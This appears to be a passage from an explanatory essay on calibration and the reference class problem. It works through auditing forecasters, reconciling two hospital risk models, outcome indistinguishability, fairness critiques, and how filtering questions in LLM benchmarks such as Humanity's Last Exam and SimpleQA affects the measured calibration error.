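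An auditor can use ordinary data to check a condition that is sufficient for individual calibration. The forecaster also takes a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 as input, and the auditor checks whether the true outcome falls at percentile $r$ of the resulting forecast. If it always does, the percentiles are uniform, as individual calibration requires. Each compound has only one outcome, but the random number can take any value, so one case is enough to test the forecaster's behaviour. With 1,000 cases, the chance that the true share of failures exceeds the sample share by more than 0.04 is at most 5 per cent. The check works in both of the auditor's worlds because it doesn't require knowing an outcome's true distribution.

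The resulting guarantee describes what would happen over many random numbers, but a user sees only one forecast and can't tell whether its median is too high or too low. Averaging many forecasts removes the randomness but also the individual calibration. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) warns that a randomized forecaster's calibration can't be taken to mean that it forecasts the correct probabilities.

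A forecaster can meet the requirement without knowing any chemistry. For each question, it could forecast a bell curve with a standard deviation of a million degrees and choose the centre at random from another bell curve of the same width around zero. Any real boiling point would then be about equally likely to fall at each percentile of the forecast. This resembles Foster's method for forecasting rain.

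To avoid such forecasts, Zhao and colleagues also reward the forecaster during training for concentrating probability near the true outcome. They found that this aim conflicts with individual calibration. When they predicted communities' crime rates, putting more weight on individual calibration generally improved calibration on the worst-calibrated group containing a fifth of the test cases, but made the forecasts less precise. The loss of precision is greatest when outcomes really vary at random, because the forecast must then be so wide that every likely outcome falls at nearly the same percentile.

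Randomization has a clearer use when people try to exploit a forecaster's mistakes. If a bank's fixed forecasts overestimate certain customers' creditworthiness, those customers have the most reason to apply for loans, and the bank may lose money even though its forecasts are calibrated on average. With random forecasts, customers can't rely on those mistakes. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, forecasters trained for individual calibration earned the bank less when customers applied at random, but more when customers applied only if they expected to gain.

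All of this concerns forecasts of a number. Zhao and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes for future work, so the auditor can't use their method to certify the model's 70 per cent.

### Assumptions that would allow a certificate

The auditor could get evidence about which world is the real one by looking up some questions twice. In the first world, each lookup is a new toss, so the two answers differ 42 per cent of the time, whereas in the second world they never differ. One disagreement would rule out the second world, and ten pairs without a disagreement would have a probability of only 0.004 in the first.

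Pairs of answers also allow the auditor to measure the model's error. If the two answers are $y_1$ and $y_2$, coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the auditor calculates

$$(y_1 - 0.7)(y_2 - 0.7).$$

On average, this product equals the squared difference between 0.7 and the question's true probability. It averages 0 in the first world and 0.21 in the second. Lee and Barber (2021) use this idea in *Distribution-free inference for regression* to construct intervals that are valid for any distribution and can still become short.

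If the auditor draws $n$ questions from $M$ equally likely ones, about $n^2/2M$ pairs will be the same question. A sample of 1,000 from a pool of 10,000 contains about 50 such pairs, although it leaves out at least 90 per cent of the pool. A sample of 1,000 from a billion almost certainly contains none. Lee and Barber prove that the intervals can shrink towards zero only if $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$, and that their length is then at best proportional to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. Halving the length therefore takes four times as many questions. Knowing how often each question occurs doesn't help, because the auditor lacks information about the answers.

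Questions to a chatbot are finite pieces of text, so they can repeat, and the assumption behind the earlier theorems isn't strictly true of them. But for repeats to help an audit of 1,000 questions, far fewer than a million different questions would have to cover most of what people ask. Repeats also don't make a confidence of 0.7 correct when the answer is an established fact, because looking it up again gives the same result, and asking the model again only shows how much its own answers vary. Even with many repeats, the interval can miss some questions, and the auditor won't know which ones.

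The auditor can get more repeats by describing the questions less precisely. If the auditor records only each question's subject, "chemistry" may come up hundreds of times. But the certificate would then apply to chemistry questions as a class, and the student with one of these questions would face the reference class problem again.

The auditor could also assume smoothness, meaning that similar questions have similar probabilities, and estimate a question's probability from the answers to similar questions. If $d$ numbers describe each question and the probability changes at a limited rate as they change, Barber gives the typical error of such an estimate from $n$ questions as proportional to $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. Halving the error takes 8 times as many questions when $d$ is 1, 4,096 times as many when $d$ is 10, and about $5 \times 10^{30}$ times as many when $d$ is 100. The auditor needs far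 fewer if the questions really vary in only a few ways.

The auditor also has to know how smooth the probabilities are. Lee and Barber note that the data can't supply this, in the sense that no method can stay valid for rougher cases and also give the shortest possible intervals for smoother ones. Some caution about assuming smoothness is warranted, because similar questions can have opposite answers. Water boils at 100 °C, while hydrogen sulphide, which has sulphur in place of water's oxygen, boils at about −60 °C. The two molecules look very similar on paper, but only water is liquid at room temperature. In the auditor's first world, the probabilities are all 0.7 and so perfectly smooth, while in the second, neighbouring questions can have probabilities of 0 and 1. Without repeated questions, the auditor's data can't distinguish these worlds, so the case for smoothness has to come from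 knowledge of the subject.

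## Two accurate models that disagree about the same patients

An audit cannot confirm that a model's probability is right for each person, but an auditor with two models can compare them. Roth and Tolbert give the example of a hospital that uses a model to estimate each patient's risk of readmission within 12 weeks of discharge, and sends nurses to visit the patients with the highest risks at home. A second model may be just as accurate overall and still give many of the same patients very different risks. Computer scientists call this "model multiplicity". In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman called it the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

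In this invented example, models A and B have estimated the risks of 1,000 patients, and the hospital now knows who came back.

| Patients | Risk from A | Risk from B | Readmitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 for whom A is higher | 0.8 | 0.5 | 110 (0.55) |
| 200 for whom B is higher | 0.3 | 0.6 | 70 (0.35) |
| 600 for whom they agree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 60 (0.10) |

Both models have a Brier score of 0.162. If the hospital can afford 200 home visits, it would send nurses to the patients in the first row if it used A and to those in the second row if it used B, so the choice of model changes who gets all 200 visits.

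Roth and Tolbert regard this as a reference class problem "at scale". A model that estimates a patient's risk in effect puts her in a class of similar patients, and another model may put her in a different class. Roth and Tolbert argue that this arbitrariness doesn't have to accumulate over thousands of patients, because a hospital with many patients can use the disagreement to find where at least one model is wrong.

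### Consistency and repair

A model $f$ is consistent on a group of patients $S$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if its average prediction for the group is close to the rate at which the outcome occurs there:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x \in S] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x \in S]\,\bigr| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x$ is a patient's record and $y$ is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. With a tolerance of 0.05, both models are consistent on the hospital as a whole, since each predicts 0.28 on average and the readmission rate was 0.24. If men and women are spread evenly over the table and have the same readmission rates, both models are also consistent on men and on women. A hospital that checked only these groups would have no reason to prefer one model over the other.

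Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a model to be consistent on every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, and they can depend on the model's own predictions, as in "women over 70 to whom the model gives a risk of about 0.2". Without groups that depend on predictions, a model could get the average right for women over 70 by overestimating the risk of some and underestimating the risk of others. The judge at the rodeo had to choose between the rate for scouts and the rate for Canadians, but a multicalibrated model has to match both, and it can do so by giving different members of each group different probabilities.

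Such models exist for any collection of groups, because there is a simple way to repair a model that fails on one of them. Let $\Delta$ be the observed rate in the group minus the model's average prediction there. The repair adds $\Delta$ to the prediction for every member of the group and leaves everyone else's alone. For one patient, the squared error falls by

$$(f - y)^2 - (f + \Delta - y)^2 = 2\Delta(y - f) - \Delta^2.$$

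This can be negative, so the repair makes some patients' predictions worse. But the average of $y - f$ over the group is $\Delta$ by definition, so the average fall in squared error is $2\Delta^2 - \Delta^2 = \Delta^2$. If the group makes up a fraction $\mu$ of all patients, the model's Brier score falls by $\mu\Delta^2$.

Repairing one group can miscalibrate another that overlaps with it, so the model may need several passes. The process must end, because every repair lowers the Brier score and the score can't go below zero. If each group contains at least 5 per cent of the patients and the tolerance is 0.05, each repair lowers the score by more than 0.05 × 0.05² = 0.000125. A model that starts with a Brier score of 0.162 therefore needs fewer than 1,300 repairs. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so the collection can be very large, though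 rare groups need more data.

Two models can be multicalibrated on the same collection of groups and still disagree about many patients, as long as the collection doesn't include a group that would expose the difference.

### Reconciling two models

With the philosopher Scott Weinstein, Roth and Tolbert had already worked out how to find such a group. Their procedure, called Reconcile, appears in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. The hospital chooses a gap $\epsilon$ that it considers important and a share of patients $\alpha$ on whom it can tolerate such a gap. It also needs outcomes for patients whose records played no part in training either model. Then it repeats these steps:

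1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$. If they make up less than $\alpha$ of all patients, stop.
2. Divide them into those for whom A is higher and those for whom B is higher.
3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate, and calculate how much a repair would lower that model's Brier score.
4. Make the repair that lowers a score the most.

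Suppose the hospital sets both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05. The models differ by 0.3 on 40 per cent of the patients, so the procedure starts. Where A is higher, A predicts 0.8, B predicts 0.5 and the observed rate is 0.55. These patients are 20 per cent of the total, so lowering A's predictions by 0.25 would cut its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125. Raising B's by 0.05 would cut its score by only 0.0005. Where B is higher, the predictions are swapped, and lowering B's by 0.25 would also cut its score by 0.0125. Because the two largest reductions are equal, the procedure can choose either correction.

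If the procedure repairs A first, A then predicts 0.55 for the patients in the first row, and its score is 0.1495. B's prediction for them is 0.05 lower, which is within the permitted gap. In the second round, only the patients in the second row are left, and the procedure lowers B's prediction for them from 0.6 to 0.35. Both models now score 0.1495, their predictions never differ by more than 0.05, and the nurses go to the patients in the first row under either model.

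An ordinary calibration check would also have caught A's error here, because all the patients A gave 0.8 are in the same row. Errors in real models are harder to detect this way, because a model may give 0.8 both to patients whose risk it overestimates and to patients whose risk it underestimates. The errors then cancel, as they did for the history and chemistry questions.

The second step has to divide the patients by direction. Over all 400 disputed patients, A and B both predict 0.55 on average, and the observed rate is 0.45, so without the division they look equally wrong and we can't see where either one should change.

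Once the patients are divided, at least one model must fail somewhere. If the disputed patients are at least a share $\alpha$ of the total, one of the two parts contains at least $\alpha/2$. In that part one model is always higher by more than $\epsilon$, so the two averages also differ by more than $\epsilon$, and the observed rate can't be within $\epsilon/2$ of both. Repairing the model that is further away therefore lowers its Brier score by at least

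$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8}.$$

As long as the models disagree too much, the hospital can make a repair of at least this size. The scores can fall only so far, so the repairs must eventually stop, and by then the models nearly agree. If two equally accurate models still differ substantially, the hospital can improve one of them.

This is compatible with experiments in which researchers trained many equally accurate models and found that they often disagreed. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* explains that ordinary training looks for the best model of a fixed type, such as decision trees of limited depth, and several models of that type can tie for best. A repaired model can be of a different type, because it consists of the old model plus a list of corrections, each applying where two models disagreed. Restricting the type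 normally protects a model from fitting chance patterns in the data, and Reconcile gets similar protection from the limit on the number of corrections.

### The cost in rounds and patients

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the cost with two models whose Brier scores are at most 0.1. The hospital wants to be 95 per cent sure that the final models agree within 0.05 on 95 per cent of patients. The number of rounds then scales as $0.1/0.05^3 = 800$, which a computer can run in seconds. The number of patients scales as

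$$\frac{\sqrt{0.1}\,\ln 20}{0.05^{3.5}} \approx 34{,}000.$$

Both formulas show only how the quantities scale, because they leave out constant factors. The proof in the earlier paper includes them, and at the same settings it allows up to 25,600 rounds. Its bound on the data, also with constants, is about a billion patients, and that only limits the disagreement to 10 per cent of patients instead of 5. Part of the difference is that the later formula is for a method that needs less data because it reuses the same patients in each round. With new patients in each round, Roth and Tolbert's own formula gives about 960,000 before any constants.

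These are worst-case guarantees for any pair of models, and real models may need far fewer patients, as the invented pair did. The figure of 34,000 shows how the requirement grows, but a hospital could not rely on it as a sample size. Measuring even one rate takes some care. If 110 of 200 patients come back, the 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.48 to 0.62. This is enough to reject A's 0.8, but not to choose between B's 0.5 and the observed 0.55.

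More encouragingly, the requirement doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much the hospital records about each patient. The guarantee would be the same even if every record listed the position of each molecule in the patient's body. Methods that look for similar patients get much worse as the records become more detailed, but Reconcile doesn't, because it only measures averages over large groups.

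### Agreement and one patient's risk

Even when A and B nearly agree, both may be wrong about a patient's risk, because Reconcile only corrects errors that show up as disagreements. If 180 of the 600 patients in the last row had come back instead of 60, both models would still have predicted 0.1, and Reconcile would not have changed their predictions.

The agreed figure can also change when someone proposes another model. Suppose that 100 of the 200 patients in the first row have a readmission rate of 0.9 and the other 100 have a rate of 0.2, so their joint rate is still 0.55. A third model that distinguishes the two groups will disagree with A about all 200 patients. Reconciling it with A will move A's predictions from 0.55 to 0.9 for the first group and to 0.2 for the second, lowering A's Brier score by another 0.0245. A patient in the first group, for whom the original two models had agreed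 on 0.55, would now be told that her risk was 0.9, though her health hadn't changed.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* presents this openness as an advantage. It proposes "contestable" models, each with a fixed data set for settling challenges. Anyone can challenge a model by naming a group, and the model changes only if the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is far enough from the observed rate. Each successful challenge lowers the Brier score, so the number of successful challenges is limited, but the number of challenges the same data can settle grows exponentially with the size of the data set. The paper claims this process brings people who accept the same data into agreement, but notes that agreement is not the same as truth.

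The paper also considers a man called Kasey, who is among the 1 per cent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. The models' agreement about nearly everyone else doesn't help him. The paper replies that few people are in his position, so an institution can treat them with more care. It might refer them to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is better for them. At the hospital, this could mean a home visit for any patient whom either model puts above the threshold.

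That is a sensible policy, but the people in Kasey's position may have something in common. Reconcile limits how many disagreements remain, but not which patients they involve. Under the paper's guarantee, with both settings at 0.05, the two models' averages for any group containing a fifth of the patients differ by at most 0.05/0.2 + 0.05 = 0.30. For a group with 5 per cent of the patients, such as those on dialysis, there is no useful limit, and every remaining disagreement could be about them. The hospital would have to identify that group in advance and include it in its own checks.

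### Predictions that a tester cannot tell from reality

*Outcome Indistinguishability*, by Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues, compares a model with real outcomes, whereas Reconcile compares it with a rival model. In the paper's example, a medical board audits a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving for five years. The board receives a patient's file with an outcome attached, which is either what really happened or the result of a simulated coin toss weighted by the program's prediction for that patient. If the board can't tell the two kinds of file apart, the observed outcomes give it no grounds for rejecting the program.

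More precisely, let $A$ be a test that reads a file and answers 1 or 0. Let $o^*$ be the real outcome for patient $i$, and $\tilde{o}$ the simulated outcome from the model $\tilde{p}$. The model is outcome indistinguishable, for a chosen class of tests and a tolerance $\epsilon$, if every test in the class satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i, o^*; \tilde{p}) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}; \tilde{p}) = 1]\bigr| \le \epsilon.$$

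Suppose a test outputs 1 if a patient is in the first row of the table and came back. It outputs 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11 on real files, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on files simulated from the hospital's model A before its repair. The difference of 0.05 is the group's share of patients multiplied by the model's error for that group, so a large error in a small group may produce only a small difference. If the model were off by 0.5 on 1 per cent of patients, the same kind of test would show a difference of only 0.005.

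There are four versions of the definition, which differ in what the board can see of the model.

| The board sees | Size of a model that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Files and outcomes | about $s/\epsilon^2$ |
| Also the prediction for each file | about $s/\epsilon^2$ |
| Also predictions for any other patients it describes | $s \cdot q^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Also the program's code | $d^{\,2^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}}$ |

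A program's size is the number of elementary logical operations in it. The tests have size $s$ and make at most $q$ queries to the model, and a patient's record is $d$ bits long. In the last row, the tests can also grow with the length of the code they inspect. The first version is essentially equivalent to consistency on a collection of groups, and the second to multicalibration on such a collection. The difference can be large. Suppose a model gives half of a group a risk of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, but the true risks are the reverse. A board that can't use the patients' files to tell the halves apart will see as many deaths as the model predicted for the whole group. If it also sees the individual predictions, it can notice that 70 per cent of the patients with a prediction of 0.3 died.

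The cost rises steeply in the third version. With a tolerance of 0.1, $1/\epsilon^2$ is 100. Ignoring constants, a model that passes either of the first two versions is then about 100 times as large as the tests. If the board can make even two queries, the factor becomes $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. This formula is only an upper limit, but the paper also shows that some such growth is probably unavoidable. A board that can query the model can use its answers to carry out calculations that would be too long for the board alone. The proof arranges patients' outcomes in levels, so that the correct answers at one level help the board check harder answers at the next. A model that passes must then be able to solve the hardest problems itself, even though each test is short. (This assumes that a well-known problem, counting the groups of people in a network who all know one another, is as hard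 as it seems.)

Dwork and her colleagues draw a practical conclusion from this for American courts, which often use programs to predict whether defendants will offend again. Auditors can run much stronger tests if they can submit cases of their own than if they only receive past predictions, so courts that use these programs should at least let auditors submit cases.

None of the four versions guarantees that the model's probabilities are close to the real ones. Suppose half of all patients come back, and a strong cipher applied to their record numbers determines which ones. A model that gives everyone 0.5 will pass any test that a board could complete in practice, but someone with the key would know that every patient's risk is 0 or 1. No one could tell the auditor's two worlds apart because the data were the same in both. Here the files contain enough information to predict every outcome,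 and the board lacks only the computing power to use it.

Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) state in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* that the best test's advantage is never more than the average distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones. The two are equal if the class contains every possible test, which would close this gap. In the cipher example, one of those tests uses the key to check whether the outcome is the right one. It answers 1 on all real files and on half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.5, which is also the average distance between the model's probability of 0.5 and the real risk of 0 or 1.

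In practice, someone has to choose the tests. Hu and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a designer with limited data can concentrate on the worst mistakes. If an obstruction detector for a self-driving car is wrong 1 per cent of the time, that is tolerable when the errors involve leaves on the road but terrible when they all involve parked vehicles. Hu and colleagues would sometimes prefer a model with twice the average error if it did much better on the chosen tests. But the verdict on a model then depends on which groups somebody thought important, just as a single patient's probability depends on her reference class.

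### Emily's score

Calibration within groups is also a popular standard of fairness. Its defenders often say that if a risk score is calibrated both for black people and for white people, a score of 8 "means the same thing" whoever receives it. The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) rejects this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, arguing that everyone belongs to many groups and only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all of them. (The first author of the paper on sample complexity is a different Hu, the computer scientist Lunjia Hu.)

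A predictor that makes any errors can't be calibrated on every group, because it isn't calibrated on the group of people it gets wrong. At the hospital, 110 of the 200 patients in the first row were readmitted. Those 110 form a group with a readmission rate of 1, but model A gives them 0.55 even after its repair.

One could call this test unfair, because nobody can identify those 110 patients when they leave the hospital. *Outcome Indistinguishability* relies on the same idea, counting an error only if some permitted test can find it. But Hu has another example that uses only race, age and sex, which define eight equally common groups. Everyone in it has a score of 8, which is supposed to mean a probability of 80 per cent.

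| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, because each row averages 80 per cent. It isn't calibrated by sex, because the men average 92.5 per cent and the women 67.5. Emily is a white woman of 20 with a score of 8. Her probability is 80 per cent if we group her by race or by age, 67.5 per cent by sex, and 70 per cent by all three. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these probabilities her score means.

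Multicalibration would help somewhat. If the collection included women with a score of 8, the repair would lower Emily's figure from 80 to 67.5 per cent and reduce the Brier score among these women by 0.125², or about 0.016. If it included all eight kinds of people, her figure would be 70 per cent. But someone might then record whether she has a disability, and her figure could change again. Hu thinks multicalibration makes progress only insofar as it approaches a solution to the reference class problem. In a footnote replying to Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, she says that multicalibration may well make individual predictions more accurate, but that greater accuracy doesn't ensure that scores mean the same thing.

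She also argues that calibration does little to help interpret scores, even for someone who could solve the reference class problem. A judge who knew the right class for each defendant could look up the rate in that class and ignore the score, while a judge who didn't know it couldn't tell whether the score is calibrated on the classes that matter. A defender could make the weaker claim, which is true in this example, that a score of 8 means the same for black people as a group and white people as a group, but that doesn't tell the judge what to believe about Emily.

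Hu seems right about what a score means, and this is compatible with everything Reconcile proves. A hospital that must distribute 200 visits has good reason to want fewer errors and fewer arbitrary disagreements, whether or not there is a fact about each patient's risk. But achieving that would not settle what a score means for a single patient. Roth and Tolbert concede that scale "does not (and cannot)" remove the problem for a single person.

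### Whether deep networks escape the problem

In *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, Buchholz (2023) argues more optimistically that deep neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent AI, can overcome the problem in certain cases. A deep network can learn from very many features without just memorizing its data, so it seems to offer both the narrow class and the reliable estimate that Reichenbach wanted.

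Roth and Tolbert disagree in a footnote. They argue that training a model amounts to grouping similar cases automatically, which selects a class but doesn't justify the selection. They also point to the experiments on model multiplicity, in which equally accurate networks often gave conflicting predictions. If the networks had found the right class for each person, they should have agreed.

This is good evidence against a general solution, but Buchholz claims only that networks solve some instances. He may be right where prediction is nearly perfect. If two networks each answer 99 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, they can give different answers to at most 2 per cent of them. Hospital readmission is harder to predict, because much of what sends a patient back happens after the model has made its prediction. Two networks can then be equally accurate and still disagree about the same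 patient. Running Reconcile on them would probably bring their predictions closer together, but a third network, trained on other features of the same patients, could separate them again.

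## How the choice of test questions sets the meaning of a confidence

A hospital can test its models on its own patients, but people who ask a chatbot a question rarely have a record of how well it answered their earlier questions. They have to rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Somebody else chose those questions, and a model can be calibrated on one benchmark but not on another.

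In the study of eleven models by Michael and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was better calibrated on logic puzzles from a law school admission test than on true-or-false trivia questions. On the puzzles, its stated confidence averaged 98 per cent and its accuracy was 97 per cent, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. On the trivia, its confidence averaged 99 per cent but its accuracy was only 85 per cent, with an ECE of 0.15. OpenAI's o3 was better calibrated on the trivia, with an ECE of 0.04 there and 0.15 on the puzzles. Each cell of the table gives a model's average confidence and then its accuracy, in per cent.

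| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false trivia | 99, 85 | 83, 86 | 92, 84 |
| Law school puzzles | 98, 97 | 82, 97 | 71, 45 |
| School science | 95, 98 | 83, 98 | 92, 97 |
| Reading comprehension | 93, 99 | 76, 98 | 83, 99 |

o3's average confidence stayed between 76 and 83 per cent on all four sets. It was best calibrated on the trivia mainly because its accuracy there happened to be closest to its usual confidence.

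A user who sees "98 per cent" from Gemini 2.5 Pro needs to know which row applies to her question. The benchmark serves as a reference class, although people who report calibration errors seldom call it one. Her question didn't come from any of these benchmarks, and it may resemble several.

Even a benchmark's name may not identify the class of questions exactly. Michael and colleagues started with 230 law school puzzles and kept only the 86 that every model had answered in a usable form. Gemini's ECE of 0.01 was measured on those 86 and might have been different on the other 144.

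### The same confidence in a different mix

The model from the first example, which gave 70 per cent confidence to every answer, got 90 per cent of its history questions and 50 per cent of its chemistry questions right. If the test has 80 history and 20 chemistry questions instead of 50 of each, the model will get 72 + 10 = 82 right. With 20 history and 80 chemistry questions, it will get 18 + 40 = 58 right. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.12 in both cases, though the model hasn't changed.

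In general, the accuracy of the answers with confidence $p$ is a weighted average over the kinds of question in the test:

$$\text{acc}(p) = \sum_k w_k(p)\,a_k(p).$$

Here $w_k(p)$ is the share of those answers that belong to kind $k$, and $a_k(p)$ is the model's accuracy on them. The test maker controls the shares. Depending on the mix, this model's accuracy when it says "70 per cent" can be anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent, and it equals 70 per cent only when exactly half of the questions are about history.

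A model that gives 90 per cent confidence to its history answers and 50 per cent to its chemistry answers stays calibrated in every mix of the two subjects. If each $a_k(p)$ equals $p$, their weighted average is also $p$, whatever the weights. Calibration within subjects is useful in practice because nobody knows in advance what mix of questions a user will ask. But it protects only against changes in the mix of subjects, so a test with more organic chemistry could still make the 50 per cent figure for chemistry inaccurate.

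### Keeping only the questions that models fail

A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything on it correctly. Test makers therefore often test new questions on existing models and discard the ones those models can answer. This filtering can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model gives 70 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Before testing it, the test maker gives the questions to a filtering model, which also gets 700 right, and keeps the 300 that the filtering model got wrong. The result depends on how the two models' errors are related:

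- If both models fail on the same questions, the tested model gets none of the 300 right. Its confidence is 70 points too high.
- If their errors are independent, the tested model gets about 210 of the 300 right, and it still looks calibrated.

Real models probably fall somewhere in between. If the correlation between the errors is $\varphi$, the tested model's accuracy on the remaining questions is $0.7(1-\varphi)$. With a correlation of 0.5, this accuracy is 35 per cent, half the stated confidence, even though the model's calibration on the original 1,000 questions is unchanged.

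Two models' errors can be independent within each subject but still related across the whole test, because both models find the same subject harder. Suppose both get 90 per cent of history questions and 50 per cent of chemistry questions right. From 50 questions in each subject, a filter that keeps only those the other model got wrong would keep about 5 history and 25 chemistry questions. The tested model should get about 4.5 + 12.5 = 17 of these 30 right, or 57 per cent. If it gave every question 70 per cent confidence, it was calibrated on the full set but looks overconfident on the filtered one, which is five-sixths chemistry. A model that gave 90 per cent to history and 50 per cent to chemistry would still be calibrated, so this kind of filter can show whether a model recognises which questions are hard.

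Users can filter questions too. A student who uses the model only for questions another chatbot couldn't help her with chooses questions much as the test maker does, and the model's usual calibration may not hold for them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them academics. One question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone supports in hummingbirds.

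Contributors first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. From over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed and went to human reviewers, who chose the final set.

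The eight models in the first results had accuracies between 2.7 and 13.4 per cent and calibration errors between 73 and 89 per cent. These are root mean square errors, a relative of the ECE that gives more weight to large gaps:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracies are "partially by design", but they take the calibration errors as a sign that models fail to detect when a question exceeds their abilities.

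Selection alone could produce errors of this size. A single filtering model that answered 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts correctly, or 81 per cent, and always gave 81 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the attempts. But on the 13,000 questions it got wrong, which are the ones that pass the filter, its calibration error would be 81 per cent. The actual filtering used several models, and contributors were trying to write questions that models would fail. Still, the example shows that the calibration error on the final questions isn't enough by itself to distinguish bad self-knowledge from selection.

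The results also suggest that models mostly miss the same questions, rather than making errors independently. GPT-4o, which was used to filter the questions, got only 2.7 per cent right when tested on them again, so its failures were mostly repeatable. Grok 2, which was not used in the filtering, got 3.0 per cent.

A question about hummingbird tendons looks difficult, and a model could lower its confidence for that reason without knowing how anyone chose it. This seems a fair defence of Phan and colleagues, but only as far as the difficulty is visible. Among questions that look equally hard, the filter kept the ones that models got wrong, and no model can allow for that unless it knows it is taking this exam.

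More recent results show that models differ in how much they lower their confidence. In Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking, run by Scale AI, one of the exam's two creators, the most accurate model scores 54.8 per cent and has a calibration error of 39. The next two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.50 and 46.44 per cent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Both took the same filtered exam, so the filter alone can't explain this difference.

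However, a small calibration error on this exam doesn't make a model well calibrated in general. A model that answered 47 per cent of the exam's questions correctly and always stated 47 per cent confidence would have a calibration error of zero on the exam, but would be badly underconfident on school science.

The class of questions behind these figures is also changing. Contributors filtered the questions against models from 2024, and newer models may fail on different ones, which would weaken the filter's effect. Scale Labs reports that a September 2026 version of the exam replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so calibration errors on the two versions are measured on different sets of questions.

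### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the filtering models fail all 20 of these and 20 per cent of the other 980. Then 216 questions pass the filter, and the share with a wrong official answer rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent.

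*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and classing the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer had been wrong. The paper also found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the exam's questions or answers. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the original exam may therefore have come from confident, correct answers that were marked wrong because of these errors.

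The checkers used models' answers as one sign that a question might be faulty. This could bias the revised answer key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit the levels of confidence it can confirm. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows every answer and always states 100 per cent confidence will be marked right 97 per cent of the time. Such a benchmark cannot show whether a confidence of 99 per cent is justified.

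### SimpleQA

The SimpleQA benchmark contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Wei and colleagues, who created it, had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3 per cent. The question writers looked at four answers to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong.

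This filter is weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose four models each answer 70 per cent of the candidate questions correctly and their errors are independent. Then 76 per cent of the questions pass the filter, and each model is right on about 61 per cent of those. A fifth model with independent errors would still be right on 70 per cent. But if all the models fail on the same questions, they all score zero, as they would under the stricter rule.

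To see whether the filter had made the questions hard only for GPT-4, Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38 per cent, so the questions were hard for both. But Claude declined to answer 35 per cent of them, and GPT-4o only 1 per cent. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5 per cent right and GPT-4o 38 per cent. When a model declines hard questions, it changes the set of questions on which people measure its accuracy.

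The original report on SimpleQA shows calibration as curves and gives no single number for calibration error. On the same questions, OpenAI's o1-preview was overconfident when asked to state its confidence, but close to calibrated when its confidence was measured by how often its repeated answers agreed.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later reduced the benchmark to 1,000 questions because of concerns about wrong reference answers, near-duplicates and a mix of questions that overrepresented some topics. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 score of 55.6 on the new version. F1 combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, and doesn't measure calibration.

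### Calibration that does not transfer

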